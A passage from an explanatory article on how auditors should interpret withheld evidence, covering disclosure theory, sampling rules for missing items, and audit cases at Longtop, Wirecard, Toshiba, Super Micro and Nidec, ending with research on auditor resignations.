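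Economists call this process unravelling, and Smith illustrates it with university grades in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*. Suppose students' averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0, and only those with 3.8 or more reveal them. An employer will then expect a silent student to have about 2.9, the midpoint of the remaining range, so everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 does better by revealing their average. Once they do, the employer's guess for a silent student falls to 2.45. Students above 2.45 then reveal theirs too, and this continues until only the student with 2.0 has nothing to gain by revealing.

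Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a general version. In his model, a salesman can hide facts about a product but cannot misreport them, and the buyer knows this. Since the salesman can always reveal everything, the buyer's estimate is never lower than it would be under full disclosure. A rational buyer's estimates are also right on average, so they can never be too high either, and the buyer learns everything relevant about every product. Milgrom called the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism".

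If this logic always held, every company with sound accounts would open its files to avoid suspicion. The refusal rate among sound companies would fall to zero, and the 24% would rise to 100%.

Three conditions must hold, however. The buyer must be able to verify what the seller reveals, revealing it must cost nothing, and the buyer must know that the seller has the information. On the last condition, Milgrom acknowledges that the proof assumes the buyer can check even the statement "I have reported everything I know". Management confirms something very close to this in its representation letter, but an auditor cannot check it.

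Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time to take in only some of the facts. The salesman then shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that everything else is no better than the worst fact shown. An auditor with time to read 60 invoices out of 2,000 would be in the same position if management picked the 60. Auditors have a better defence than the buyer because they can choose the invoices themselves.

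### When silence may be innocent

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold news, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would not affect the company's future earnings. One answer is that outsiders do not know whether managers have any news. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, analysed the case where investors cannot tell whether a silent manager has bad news or no news. Disclosure is then only partial, because managers who withhold bad news can be mistaken for managers who have no news.

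In Grossman's apple example, suppose that every number from 0 to 100 is equally likely, and that one seller in four has never counted the apples and cannot prove it. Smith's equations imply that a seller who has counted will stay silent if the box holds fewer than about 33 apples. Out of 100 sellers, 25 have not counted, and their boxes hold 50 apples on average. Another 25 have counted fewer than 33, and their boxes hold about 17 on average. Buyers cannot tell the two groups apart, so they value every unlabelled box at 33 apples. A seller with an almost empty box is therefore paid for 33 apples, and so are the sellers who have not counted, although their boxes hold 50 on average.

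If only one seller in sixteen has not counted, the cut-off and the value of an unlabelled box both fall to 20. An auditor can therefore make silence more revealing by finding out whether the evidence exists. They might ask the IT department for a list of files, or ask a junior employee whether anyone wrote the report. Sometimes the auditor already knows that the evidence exists. Every bank account has a balance, so a finance director who will not let the auditor write to the bank must be blocking access to real evidence.

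Bad news from another source may also prompt disclosure. Jung and Kwon note that when investors learn something bad on their own, a silent manager may release information showing that matters are less bad than they fear, which reveals that the manager had it all along. An auditor who obtains a worrying figure from a customer or supplier might get the same reaction from the audited party.

Disclosure can also be expensive. A company may have to pay someone to verify the information, or competitors may be able to use it. In Verrecchia's 1983 model, which Smith sets out in simplified form, disclosure has a fixed cost. If a label costs the same as 10 apples, sellers with fewer than 20 apples leave it off, and buyers value an unlabelled box at 10. If it costs the same as 50 apples or more, nobody prints a label, and buyers learn nothing from a missing one.

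Smith suggests that which of these explanations applies depends on the setting. Companies often redact contracts that they must file with the SEC. They know what the contracts contain, so the likelier reason is that disclosure would harm them. (An AI developer that redacts a safety report for fear of helping rivals is making the same kind of argument.) When a drug company is waiting on a clinical trial, outsiders may not know whether it has a result yet.

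*Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) combines the two explanations by giving each manager a disclosure cost that outsiders cannot observe. If everyone has the same cost, the result is Verrecchia's model. If the cost is either zero or infinite, the result is Dye's, since a manager with an infinite cost stays silent just as one with no evidence does. The paper also shows that, contrary to a common belief, a disclosure cost is not always enough to stop the unravelling. Where very large losses are frequent enough, silence looks so bad that companies may disclose even unfavourable news despite the cost.

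When Bertomeu and colleagues fitted the model to managers' earnings forecasts, they found a substantial amount of bad news, which the older models with a fixed cost or no cost have trouble explaining. Smith gives further reasons why managers volunteer bad news, including fear of lawsuits and the value of a reputation for candour. So managers do not always hide whatever they can.

Auditors can often make disclosure less harmful to the company, for example by offering to read a sensitive contract in the company's own offices and keep its terms confidential. This removes many of the honest reasons for refusing, so a manager who still refuses looks considerably more suspicious. For the same reason, a refusal to show evidence to an auditor should generally raise more suspicion than a refusal to publish it. Legally privileged documents may be an exception, if the company's lawyers fear that showing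 them to any outsider would waive the privilege.

### Missing items in a sample

Auditors cannot treat a refusal as proof of the worst case when choosing an opinion on the accounts as a whole, but they must do something very similar in sampling.

Auditors seldom check every payment a company makes. They pick some, test them and apply the result to the rest. Under paragraph 11 of the FRC's *ISA (UK) 530 (Updated September 2025)* (2025), an auditor who cannot test a selected item, even by a suitable alternative procedure, must count it as an error. The error is called a "deviation" in a test of whether the company follows its own procedures and a "misstatement" in a test of amounts.

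Suppose the wholesaler requires a manager to approve every payment. The auditor selects 60 payments at random and asks for the approvals. The company supplies 54, all in order, but not the other six. How many payments in the whole year might lack approval?

An auditor who dropped the six missing items would have 54 tests and no errors. Auditors usually express such a result as a 95% upper bound, the highest error rate that would still have a 5% chance of producing so few errors. With no errors in 54 tests, (1 − rate)^54 = 0.05, so the bound is 5.4%. Counting the six as errors gives six in 60 and a bound of about 19%. If the auditor had decided beforehand to tolerate a rate of up to 6%, the control would pass by the first method and fail badly by the second.

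| Treatment of the six missing approvals | Errors in the sample | Best estimate of the error rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 0 of 54 | 0% | 5.4% |
| Replace them with six others that turn out clean | 0 of 60 | 0% | 4.9% |
| Count them as errors | 6 of 60 | 10% | about 19% |

Asking for six other payments, as in the middle row, produces the most flattering result in the table. Auditors may be tempted to do it because the extra work feels like extra care. The FRC allows a replacement only where the test does not apply to the item, such as a cheque that the company properly cancelled.

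Dropping the missing items misleads the auditor most when management chooses what to withhold. If 10% of the wholesaler's payments lack approval and the finance director holds back every one of these that the auditor selects, a typical sample of 60 will look like the one in the example. An auditor who drops the six missing payments will then put the upper bound at about half the true rate. A larger sample makes the auditor more confident in this false result. With 600 payments, 540 of them clean and 60 missing, the bound falls to about 0.6%. An auditor who counts the 60 missing payments as errors correctly estimates the rate at 10%, with an upper bound of about 12%.

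The rule is unfair to a company that has lost documents by accident. If a burst pipe destroyed the six approvals, they were probably no worse than the others, and 19% is far too pessimistic. The FRC gives lost documentation as an example of when the rule applies and makes no exception for accidents. That seems defensible, because the auditor usually cannot tell a real accident from a staged one, and the company can protect its files better than the auditor can.

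For tests of amounts, the auditor projects an amount of money instead of a rate. Suppose the sampled invoices total €600,000 out of yearly sales of €12 million, and the auditor cannot verify €30,000 of them. That is 5% of the sample, so a simple projection gives a misstatement of 5% of yearly sales, or €600,000. If this exceeds the amount the auditor has decided to tolerate, the FRC says the sample does not provide a reasonable basis for a conclusion. The auditor can then do more testing or ask management to investigate.

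The auditor must also investigate the cause of the errors. If all six missing approvals come from the same warehouse or the same month, the auditor can examine every payment that shares that feature. The FRC adds that such errors may be intentional. An auditor can dismiss an error as an anomaly only with a high degree of certainty that it is not typical, and the FRC expects this to happen only in "extremely rare" circumstances.

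The rule cannot help with payments the company never recorded, so auditors still have to test separately whether the list they select from is complete.

### Readers who trust silence too much

Real people are less suspicious of silence than the buyers in Grossman's model, who work out what it means and act on it. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory game in which a sender could either disclose private information to a receiver or keep quiet. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about what the senders had withheld.

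The researchers also asked the players what they expected of each other. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would react were accurate on average, and how much senders withheld closely followed those beliefs. Senders therefore seem to have known that withholding would work. If receivers overestimate what silent senders have, that is enough to stop the unravelling, even when silence has no innocent explanation. For example, if buyers think that an unlabelled apple box holds 30 apples, every seller with fewer than 30 will leave the label off, and the unlabelled boxes will hold about 15 on average.

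Jin and colleagues found this excess of trust when receivers did not get repeated feedback on their guesses. That should worry auditors. A receiver in a laboratory can learn the answer within minutes, but an auditor who wrongly trusted a silent manager may find out only years later, through a restatement, or never.

### Auditors who don't like to ask

Some evidence is missing because the auditor didn't press for it. Auditors in their first or second year of work often collect the evidence, and the managers they question may be decades older and know the accounts far better. *Research Insights*, a summary from the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC), says these meetings can be awkward or intimidating for the junior auditor.

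Bennett and Hatfield (2013), in *The Effect of the Social Mismatch between Staff Auditors and Client Management*, studied this mismatch with a survey and an experiment. They found that junior auditors who faced a more senior and knowledgeable manager tended to collect less evidence, apparently to avoid another uncomfortable conversation. About half of the participants who did not collect everything then wrote up their work vaguely or inappropriately. A supervisor who reads such a file may not realise that evidence is missing.

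Cahyonowati and Darsono, in *Pengaruh Auditor-Client Social Mismatch dan Tipe Supervisor terhadap Kualitas Audit*, ran a related experiment with accounting students at a state university in Central Java. They varied the social mismatch and the type of supervisor, and the mismatch had an effect in the same direction. Seeing the result in a second country is encouraging, though students playing auditors may be easier to intimidate than auditors are.

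Requesting information by e-mail affects the client's answers, though it may seem an obvious remedy for an auditor's shyness. In *The effects of an auditor's communication mode and professional tone* (Saiewitz and Kida, 2018), experienced business professionals played the client and received an auditor's request for information about a possible accounting adjustment. The request came by e-mail, as audio or in a visual form, and its wording was either more or less professional.

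In Saiewitz and Kida's experiment, people who got the auditor's request by e-mail gave answers that favoured the client's position more than those who heard or saw the auditor. A less professional tone had a similar effect. The results also suggest that clients who have given a slanted reply are less likely to accept a correction that reduces the company's profit. All the clients replied, so the experiment did not test outright refusals. The auditor would have had an answer to every request, but the answers would have been less useful than they looked.

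A survey in *Email versus In-Person Audit Inquiry* (2018) offers an explanation. Clients generally regarded in-person requests as more important and urgent, and felt that e-mail let them craft a reply more carefully to support the company's position. An audit firm that tells its juniors to send e-mails may therefore ask more questions but get fewer candid answers. The sensible compromise is probably to request routine documents by e-mail and ask about anything contentious in person, with a more senior auditor in the room.

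Shyness may also be less common than the experiments suggest. Most of the junior auditors surveyed for *The Role of Communication Mode in Auditor-Client Interactions* (2020) said they preferred to meet clients face to face, although they used e-mail about as often. An auditor who generally prefers meetings can still dread one particular finance director, so both findings can be right.

In all of these experiments, the researchers decided who received which treatment, so they can say with some confidence that the e-mail or the mismatch caused the difference. The experiments don't establish how large the effect would be in a real audit. Many studies in this field use students. *The joint impact of management expressed confidence and response timing*, for instance, had 69 of them stand in for auditors reading clients' e-mails. Laboratory sessions also leave out the months of negotiation, the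 filing deadline and the supervisor who may send a junior back for the missing file. And since no volunteer risks prison for fraud, an experiment cannot show how often managers with something to hide refuse a request, a figure required to apply Bayes' rule.

Interviews restore some of this context, but they rely on what people choose to tell a researcher. Insight Magazine reports on a study in which Gimbar and co-authors interviewed junior and senior staff at the Big Four and at regional audit firms about power in collecting evidence. Gimbar, a former auditor, notes that management pays the auditor although the auditor works for investors, and recalls that colleagues in practice always talked about having a "client service role". A student in a laboratory has no client to lose, and so doesn't face the pressure on a junior who has to ask the people who pay the firm for the same file a third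 time.

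## Company audits in which evidence was blocked or forged

The auditors of Longtop, Wirecard, Toshiba, Super Micro and Nidec could lose a client or end up in court, unlike students in a laboratory. Public information about each company shows what evidence was missing, what the auditor did, what outsiders heard and what later proved true.

### Longtop, 2011

Longtop Financial Technologies made software for Chinese financial companies and listed its shares in New York in 2007. Deloitte's Chinese firm had given it six clean opinions in a row and was close to a seventh when it went back to the banks in May 2011 to recheck the company's cash. RealClearMarkets' *Chinese Frauds Fooled Even Big Investors* (2011) notes that Deloitte never explained why it rechecked. Local branches had sent the earlier confirmations, but this time Deloitte apparently asked the banks' headquarters.

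Longtop's earlier bank confirmations were false, apparently because people in the branches were helping the company. They had looked like good evidence. China Digital Times points out that Deloitte got them directly from the banks, whereas PwC had let the Indian technology company Satyam supply its own and missed a huge fraud there.

Going Concern, an accounting news site, reproduces Deloitte's letter of 22 May resigning as Longtop's auditor. When the auditors made follow-up visits to banks, staff there told them that the banks had no record of certain transactions, that earlier confirmations were false and that Longtop had large loans which those confirmations left out. Deloitte started a formal second round of bank confirmations on 17 May, and Longtop's officials stopped it within hours. They told banks that Deloitte was not the company's auditor, seized confirmation papers on bank premises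 and threatened to detain Deloitte's staff unless they left their audit files behind. On 20 May Longtop's chairman told a Deloitte partner by telephone that there had been fake revenue in the past, and therefore fake cash, and that "senior management" was involved.

Longtop made the letter public in a filing on 23 May, a day after the resignation. According to the SEC, Deloitte also warned that investors could no longer rely on its audit reports for earlier years. Shareholders had little chance to act on the warning because the shares had last traded on 16 May, at $18.93, according to CIOL's *SEC investigating Longtop financial of China*.

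Longtop then said that nobody should rely on its annual reports for 2008, 2009 and 2010, according to Fox Business' *China's Longtop gets Wells notice from SEC*. The New York Stock Exchange delisted it on 29 August. According to the law firm White & Case, the SEC served a subpoena for Deloitte's working papers on 27 May, but Deloitte's Shanghai firm did not obey it. The auditor, which had complained that Longtop withheld evidence, argued that Chinese law left it no choice.

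### Wirecard, 2020

EY gave Wirecard, a German payments company, clean audit opinions for years while the Financial Times published evidence that some of the company's customers did not exist. In October 2019 Wirecard's supervisory board hired KPMG to investigate. KPMG could trace transactions back to their origin, which auditors seldom do, but unlike an audit, its investigation would not lead to an opinion.

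The accusations centred on "third-party acquiring". In countries where Wirecard had no licence, partner firms processed card payments for customers it had referred to them. Wirecard booked the fees as revenue, but little of the money reached its accounts. Most of it supposedly went to a trustee, to be held in case the partners suffered losses. KPMG's *Report Concerning the Independent Special Investigation* (2020) puts these payments at around €1 billion for 2016 to 2018. Only €85 million, about 8%, went to accounts at Wirecard Bank, and even the statements for those accounts came from a Wirecard subsidiary.

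KPMG asked for bank statements from the trustee's accounts, the original transaction data and the partners' contracts with customers, but got none of them for those three years. Instead, it received contracts with the partners, the partners' own statements, screenshots, and letters from the trustee confirming a balance.

Each of the trustee's letters gave one figure per company and listed no payments. Wirecard's accountants adjusted the ledger to match these figures every quarter, so KPMG found no discrepancies when it compared the ledger with the letters.

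The trustee resigned in late 2019 and, according to Wirecard, stopped answering its questions. A law firm took over and said the money was now at two other banks. The first statements KPMG saw from those banks did not mention Wirecard. During KPMG's visit on 4 March 2020, an employee at a branch of one bank said that the money was Wirecard's. Scanned letters dated 16 and 17 March, addressed to EY, then named Wirecard companies as the owners. KPMG still wanted replies sent directly to it by the departments responsible for such enquiries, since confirmation from a branch can be unreliable, as it was at Longtop. KPMG was told that these replies would take longer because of the pandemic.

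Other documents arrived months late or just before KPMG stopped accepting evidence on the morning of 24 April. On 22 April, KPMG received contract terms it had long been missing. The next day, EY handed over minutes of Wirecard's quarterly meetings with the partners in 2016 and 2017, although Wirecard had told KPMG that nobody took formal minutes at them. KPMG did not check whether the late documents were authentic. Wirecard's management never signed the final representation letter that KPMG had requested.

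KPMG concluded that it could not determine whether the revenue existed. On 28 April Wirecard (2020) announced that KPMG had found no incriminating evidence of balance-sheet forgery, which was narrowly accurate but very misleading. Five days later, Wirecard's *Key aspects of the KPMG report on the independent special review* (2020) described the revenue as verified by the standards of an annual audit. It cited the contracts, invoices and balance confirmations that KPMG had called insufficient for its purpose.

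Wirecard blamed the pandemic for the late documents and said that third parties controlled most of the data, according to Accounting Today's *Wirecard says KPMG could not review all data for audit*. ZDNet's *Auditor warned Wirecard KPMG report needed 'context' ahead of accounts scandal* reports that EY had seen a draft of KPMG's report a day before publication and had told Wirecard that KPMG could not account for roughly half of the company's revenue and all of its operating profit.

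In June 2020 the two banks said that the letters were forgeries, and EY refused to sign Wirecard's 2019 accounts. According to a review of German supervision by ESMA, the EU's securities markets authority, Wirecard said on 22 June that €1.9 billion of its cash probably did not exist. The company filed for insolvency three days later.

In 2022 a Munich court declared Wirecard's 2017 and 2018 accounts void. In 2023 APAS, the German body that oversees auditors, found that EY had breached its professional duties in the audits for 2016 to 2018. It fined the firm €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies, banks and insurers. In February 2025 the Bavarian Supreme Regional Court kept claims against EY out of the investors' collective test case, without deciding whether EY was liable.

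### Toshiba, 2017

Toshiba's American nuclear subsidiary, Westinghouse, had run up enormous cost overruns on four reactors. Toshiba's auditor, PwC Aarata, wanted to know whether the company should have booked the losses earlier, though nobody accused Toshiba of inventing money. Under accounting rules, when such a loss must be booked depends on what managers knew, or should have known, at the time. The evidence was therefore in e-mails, forecasts and people's recollections, which are harder to verify than a bank balance.

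On 11 April 2017, Toshiba published a nine-month loss of ¥532 billion ($4.8 billion) without the approval of its auditor, PwC (World Nuclear News, *Toshiba granted extension to accounting deadline*). The chief executive spoke of irreconcilable differences with PwC over past reports. When a reporter asked about replacing PwC, the chairman of the audit committee said he would like to consider "various options" (Fortune, 2017). Auditors usually turn to the audit committee in a dispute with management, but Toshiba's committee does not seem to have given PwC much help, at least in public.

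PwC continued the audit. Toshiba missed its June deadline, obtained an extension and filed on 10 August. PwC gave a qualified opinion on the accounts and an adverse opinion on internal controls because Toshiba had booked the Westinghouse losses late. The investigation had found an error where evidence had previously been missing, so the qualification concerned actual rather than possible effects.

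An auditor qualifies an opinion only over something material, but The Japan Times (2017) explained a qualified opinion as meaning that the results contained minor problems, so readers may not have noticed how serious Toshiba's was. The company's annual net loss was ¥965.7 billion, according to World Nuclear News' *Toshiba reports financial results, avoids delisting*.

The opinion helped Toshiba avoid delisting, and some people suspected a political favour. Reuters' *PwC Japan exec denies political pressure on Toshiba audit* (2017) reports that the head of PwC Aarata denied any pressure. Outsiders had no good way to verify this. The losses were real, since Westinghouse went bankrupt, but Toshiba and PwC Aarata never agreed on which year they belonged to.

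### Super Micro, 2024

In late July 2024, EY told the audit committee of its client Super Micro Computer, a Californian server maker, that it was worried about governance, transparency and internal controls. The board created a special committee with one member, a lawyer who joined the board in August for that purpose. The special committee gave EY its interim findings on 2 October, and EY resigned on 24 October.

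Super Micro made EY's resignation public on 30 October. EY wrote that new information meant it could no longer rely on representations from management or the audit committee. It added that it was "unwilling to be associated with the financial statements prepared by management", as quoted in Intelligize's *Split with EY the Latest Bad News for Super Micro*. In the published passages, EY did not identify any false figure or forged document. The shares fell by about a third, according to ABC News' *Super Micro Computer's shares plunge 33% after server maker's accounting firm quits*.

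Supermicro's *Form 8-K* (2024), filed on 2 December, reports that lawyers and forensic accountants spent more than 11,500 hours on the committee's work and interviewed 68 witnesses. They reviewed 52 sales, including two picked by EY, and did not disagree with the company's accounting for any of them. The committee found no evidence of misconduct by management and said the facts did not support EY's resignation or conclusions.

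However, the same filing gives EY some grounds for complaint. Super Micro had rehired nine people who resigned after a 2017 investigation into its sales and revenue accounting, and it had not always told its auditor promptly. In June 2024 it signed a consulting contract with one of the nine, its former chief financial officer, without telling EY beforehand. The committee called these failures lapses in process and found no bad faith. An auditor who learned of that contract afterwards could reasonably judge the company more harshly.

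BDO, the new auditor, provided a better test of the accounts. *Super Micro just hired a new auditor* (Gerut, 2024) reported its appointment on 18 November. BDO had no past opinions on Super Micro to defend and would share the blame if EY proved right. According to CFO Dive, BDO gave a clean opinion on the accounts for the year to June 2024 but an adverse opinion on the internal controls. Supermicro (2025) announced on 25 February that it had filed every overdue report and restated nothing.

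On 19 March 2026, American prosecutors unsealed charges against three people over an alleged conspiracy to evade export controls. Supermicro's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) identifies them as a sales manager, a contractor, and a senior vice-president who was also a board member. The company was not a defendant. Prosecutors allege that the three moved at least $2.5 billion of American AI technology in a scheme to smuggle servers into China, according to Reuters' *Super Micro begins independent probe after criminal case against co-founder, others*.

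In 2024 the special committee examined 11 export transactions that EY had flagged and reported no evidence that anyone at the company had tried to get round export rules. The National Law Review's *Super Micro's Export Control Issues* (2026) explains that the charges do not directly contradict this, because the earlier review mostly concerned shipments that might have gone to Russia. A second investigation ended in August 2026 with the dismissal of several employees. Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro fires several employees following investigation* reports that it found no evidence that current senior management had known of the scheme or that past accounts were unreliable. The finding about management did not cover the accused director, who had left the board in March.

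On the evidence so far, the accounts that EY refused to be associated with were sound. It is less clear whether EY was also wrong about the people, though a trial may help clarify this.

### Nidec, 2025 to 2026

Nidec, a Japanese manufacturer of electric motors, revealed suspected accounting irregularities in June 2025. The problems involved subsidiaries in Italy, Switzerland and China as well as its car inverter business, according to The Business Times' *Japan's Nidec delays results again, vows culture reform after crisis*. Nidec blamed a culture in which employees who missed profit targets were too frightened to speak up.

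PwC Japan disclaimed an opinion on Nidec's accounts for the year to March 2025, which the company filed in September 2025. A month later the Tokyo Stock Exchange gave Nidec a year to improve its internal controls or risk delisting. PwC stayed on as auditor, and on 30 September 2026 it also disclaimed an opinion on the accounts for the year to March 2026.

By then Nidec had booked write-downs of ¥632 billion (about $4 billion), compared with the roughly ¥250 billion it had expected in March, according to the Japanese magazine FACTA's *ニデックの監査法人「PwC」は正義の味方か* (2026). It also calculated that correcting past errors would reduce its net assets by ¥482 billion. PwC still could not tell whether the corrected figures were reasonable and complete, because people who had taken part in the improper accounting, or had known of it, were still helping to prepare the accounts. Some of them had previously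 given the auditor false information. Realtid's *PwC vägrar godkänna motorjättens räkenskaper*, a Swedish summary of the Financial Times's reporting, adds that the shares fell by more than 18% the next day.

At that point PwC was still working towards an opinion by the end of October (CNA, *Nidec aims for October audit sign-off as new CEO vows to*, 2026). Nidec missed its target of 28 October because it had not finished the checks PwC had requested on the staff involved. The company expected to complete its own part in November but would not say when the audit would end (CNA, *Japan's Nidec misses its target to file amended accounts with auditor's opinion*, 2026). It had also decided to sue its founder and eight former executives. A committee of outside lawyers appointed by Nidec accused the founder of failing to report suspected irregularities to the board and the auditors. Two days later,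 Nidec was still working through PwC's extra checks (Cheng, *Japan's Nidec reports update on restated financial reports*, 2026).

### The five cases compared

| Company | What the auditor could not verify | What the auditor did | What outsiders heard | What later proved true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longtop | Cash at the banks, after officials stopped a second round of confirmations | Deloitte resigned on 22 May 2011, after six clean opinions | A detailed letter, published the next day | The chairman had already admitted fake revenue and cash; the company disowned three annual reports |
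| Wirecard | Revenue from three partners, and the money a trustee held | EY gave clean opinions up to the 2018 accounts, then refused to sign in June 2020 | KPMG could not verify the revenue; Wirecard presented this as good news | €1.9 billion did not exist |
| Toshiba | When the Westinghouse losses should have appeared | PwC withheld approval in April 2017 and gave a qualified opinion in August | Results without approval, then an opinion that the press called broadly favourable | The losses were real; the right year stayed in dispute |
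| Super Micro | Whether it could trust management and the audit committee | EY resigned on 24 October 2024 | A letter about lost trust, with no false figure named | A new auditor passed the accounts, with no restatement; prosecutors later charged a director over exports |
| Nidec | Whether the corrected figures were complete | PwC disclaimed in September 2025 and September 2026, and stayed | Missing evidence, and compromised staff still preparing the accounts | Large errors, with audited corrections still overdue on 30 October 2026 |

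### Why so many documents proved so little

All of these auditors had plenty of documents. Wirecard gave KPMG more than 200 million transaction records for December 2019 alone. The records matched the partners' statements to within 0.017%, and KPMG's interim check raised no serious doubts about their authenticity. But a competent forger would produce the same match as an honest company, so it proved little. KPMG seems to have understood this, since it planned to compare the data with actual payments and to write to the merchants.

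A substitute document is stronger evidence if a dishonest company would have had trouble producing it. Such a company could easily produce scans and screenshots like Wirecard's, or a letter from a trustee nobody has checked. KPMG received no evidence that Wirecard had assessed the reliability of either of its trustees. Nidec's corrections were unfavourable to the company, which makes them more believable than a flattering figure, but staff who had lied once could admit to some of the errors and keep the rest hidden.

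Evidence obtained directly from a third party was not always reliable either, as Longtop's bank branches showed, so the auditor also had to choose whom to ask at the bank. Deloitte's follow-up visits exposed within days what six annual audits had missed, and Wirecard collapsed within days of the two banks disowning the letters. In hindsight, the decisive procedure took little effort in both cases. That is a harsh judgment of Deloitte and EY, though in 2011 an auditor with a signed reply from a bank had a reasonable basis for not inquiring further.

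KPMG could also have inferred more from the silence of Wirecard's first trustee. A company whose trustee holds €1 billion of its money can normally insist on a bank statement and will protest loudly if it doesn't get one, so Wirecard's calm was itself suspicious.

### Leaving and staying

Deloitte's resignation letter to Longtop described particular acts and quoted an admission, so it was evidence about the accounts, whereas EY's letter to Super Micro described a loss of trust and was mainly evidence about managers and directors. Investors who sold Super Micro shares on the day of the announcement seem to have treated EY's letter as evidence about the accounts too, and four months later BDO found the accounts sound. Selling was still reasonable, because nobody outside the company could see the facts behind the letter, and an auditor who distrusts management cannot easily know how much else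 is false.

Issuing disclaimers of opinion let PwC stay on as Nidec's auditor and keep asking for checks, object to particular members of staff and refuse figures it considered incomplete. A successor would have had to learn about a sprawling group from scratch, using records that the same staff kept. Much of PwC's influence came from the stock exchange's threat to delist Nidec, because the company badly needed a signed audit opinion and only its auditor could supply one. Toshiba's auditor also stayed, and went from giving no opinion to making a definite finding in four months.

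But staying has drawbacks. FACTA reports that PwC's fees from Nidec for the previous year exceeded ¥7.6 billion, and accuses the firm of profiting from the scandal after years of close relations with the founder. An auditor who stays may also have to judge errors it missed in earlier years, and may prefer explanations in which nobody could have found them. BDO had no such history at Super Micro. Nidec's investors have also gone two years without audited annual accounts.

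EY stayed on as Wirecard's auditor for years and signed clean opinions, which reassured investors but did not protect them.

### Why five cases cannot give a rate

At least three of these five companies had published false accounts, but that share is not a reliable estimate for obstructed audits in general, because these cases are well known for having gone badly. The example from Bayes' rule, in which 24% of companies that refuse a key request have misstated accounts, shows how large the distortion can be. Out of 1,000 refusals, 240 would come from companies with misstated accounts and 760 from companies with sound ones. If one in four of the companies with misstated accounts became a public scandal, and only one in 100 of the others made the news, newspaper readers would hear of 60 companies with misstated accounts and about eight with sound ones. They would then believe that almost nine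 in ten refusals hide a misstatement.

There is also an opposite bias, because a forgery that nobody detects never becomes a case. Wirecard would have looked like a successful audit client in any study that ended in 2018. According to CIOL, the chairman of the SEC wrote in April 2011 that more than 24 China-based companies had disclosed auditor resignations or accounting problems since March. That number is worrying, but a count from one dramatic year does not give a rate, and this one combines resignations with accounting problems and leaves out the companies whose auditors found nothing wrong.

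A researcher who used restatements to identify false accounts would also have missed Longtop, Wirecard and Nidec. Longtop was delisted and Wirecard became insolvent before either published corrected accounts, and Nidec had still not issued its audited corrections at the end of October 2026.

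## How often resignations and modified opinions are followed by restatements

About 8% of American companies that change auditors later announce a serious restatement, compared with about 2% of those that keep the same auditor. It seems to make little difference whether the auditor resigned or the company dismissed it. These rates come from archival studies, which count auditor changes and restatements in the public filings of thousands of companies. Such studies can estimate rates, which five well-known cases cannot, but they cover only events that companies disclosed.

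### Who resigns, and why

Auditors resign much less often than companies dismiss them. *Re-doing the audit* (Cho, Lennox and Li, 2024) examined 5,299 changes of auditor at American companies between 2005 and 2022, and 21.3% of them were resignations. About 71% of the companies had lost money in the year before the change, and 40% had recently received a "going-concern" warning, in which the auditor doubts that the company will survive.

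Departing auditors hardly ever gave being denied evidence as a reason. Only 11 of the 5,299 announcements disclosed a limit on the audit's scope, and the published rates imply that about 19 disclosed that the auditor could not rely on management, as EY did at Super Micro. Large-sample studies of resignations are therefore mostly about auditors who left for some other reason or gave none. These studies can show how reliable a warning a typical resignation is, but they reveal much less about audits that management obstructed.

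The usual explanation for an auditor's resignation is fear of being sued. Krishnan and Krishnan (1997) linked resignations to the risk of litigation and bankruptcy, according to the literature review in *Auditor Change Disclosures as Signals of Earnings Management and Risk* (2018). Shu (2000), in *Auditor resignations*, also found that auditors were more likely to resign as a client's legal exposure grew. But Shu found that auditors also resigned because they and their clients no longer suited each other, probably because the auditor had changed rather than the client. An audit firm that decides to specialise in banks might drop a furniture wholesaler, and outsiders could learn nothing about the wholesaler from that resignation.

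Auditors seem to weigh several risks together when deciding whether to resign. Ghosh and Tang (2015), in *Auditor resignation and risk factors*, found that the risk of a lawsuit, the risk of giving a wrong opinion and the risk that the client's business fails each helped to explain resignations, even with the other two accounted for. Consistent with this, Griffin and Lont (2011), in *Audit fees around dismissals and resignations*, found that both the old auditor and the new one charged unusually high fees around a resignation, while fees around a dismissal were unusually low.

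Temple University's *Auditors More Likely to Resign from Influential Clients* reports that auditors are more likely to resign from their most important clients. The pattern was strongest in small audit offices and in those without the relevant expertise. Small offices find it harder to arrange safeguards such as peer review, so resigning may be the only way they can protect their independence.

This makes it hard to learn much about causes from resignations. A company with weak finances and angry shareholders is more likely both to lose its auditor and to have errors in its accounts, so the auditor may have resigned without seeing any evidence of an error.

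### What investors make of a resignation

Researchers measure investors' reactions by comparing the change in the company's share price around the announcement with the change in the rest of the market. The difference is called the abnormal return. Shu found that prices fell after resignations, and fell further when the risk of litigation was high.

How much a resignation reveals seems to depend largely on what the company discloses. In *Do auditor resignations reduce uncertainty about the quality of firms’ financial reporting?*, Beneish, Hopkins and colleagues (2005) studied 109 resignations from 1994 to 1998. In about a quarter of them, the company disclosed a disagreement over accounting or the adequacy of its internal controls, and its shares fell. The shares of the other three-quarters, which gave no such explanation, showed no reaction. Beneish and colleagues concluded that a resignation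 is not informative by itself, though with only about 80 companies in that group, they could have missed a small fall.

The study also found that when an auditor left one client without explanation, the shares of the struggling clients it kept in the same industry tended to rise. Investors apparently reasoned that the auditor had reviewed its risky clients and was content to stay with these.

Another clue is whether the company has found a new auditor. *Auditor Change Disclosures as Signals of Earnings Management and Risk* summarises a 2008 study by Lynch, who found no abnormal return when a company announced the departure and the new auditor in the same filing. If the first filing named no successor, the shares fell by an average of 2.86% after a resignation and 1.06% after a dismissal. The lack of a successor suggests that the departure surprised the company or that other firms had turned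 it down.

These movements are small next to Super Micro's fall of about a third, but researchers' methods may understate them. Choi, Mande and Son (2020) used a longer window in *How do investors react to auditor resignations?* and found that prices began to fall 60 days before the announcement and kept falling for at least 30 days afterwards. News of the resignations may have leaked, or the companies' troubles may have both lowered their share prices and led their auditors to resign.

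### Which came first

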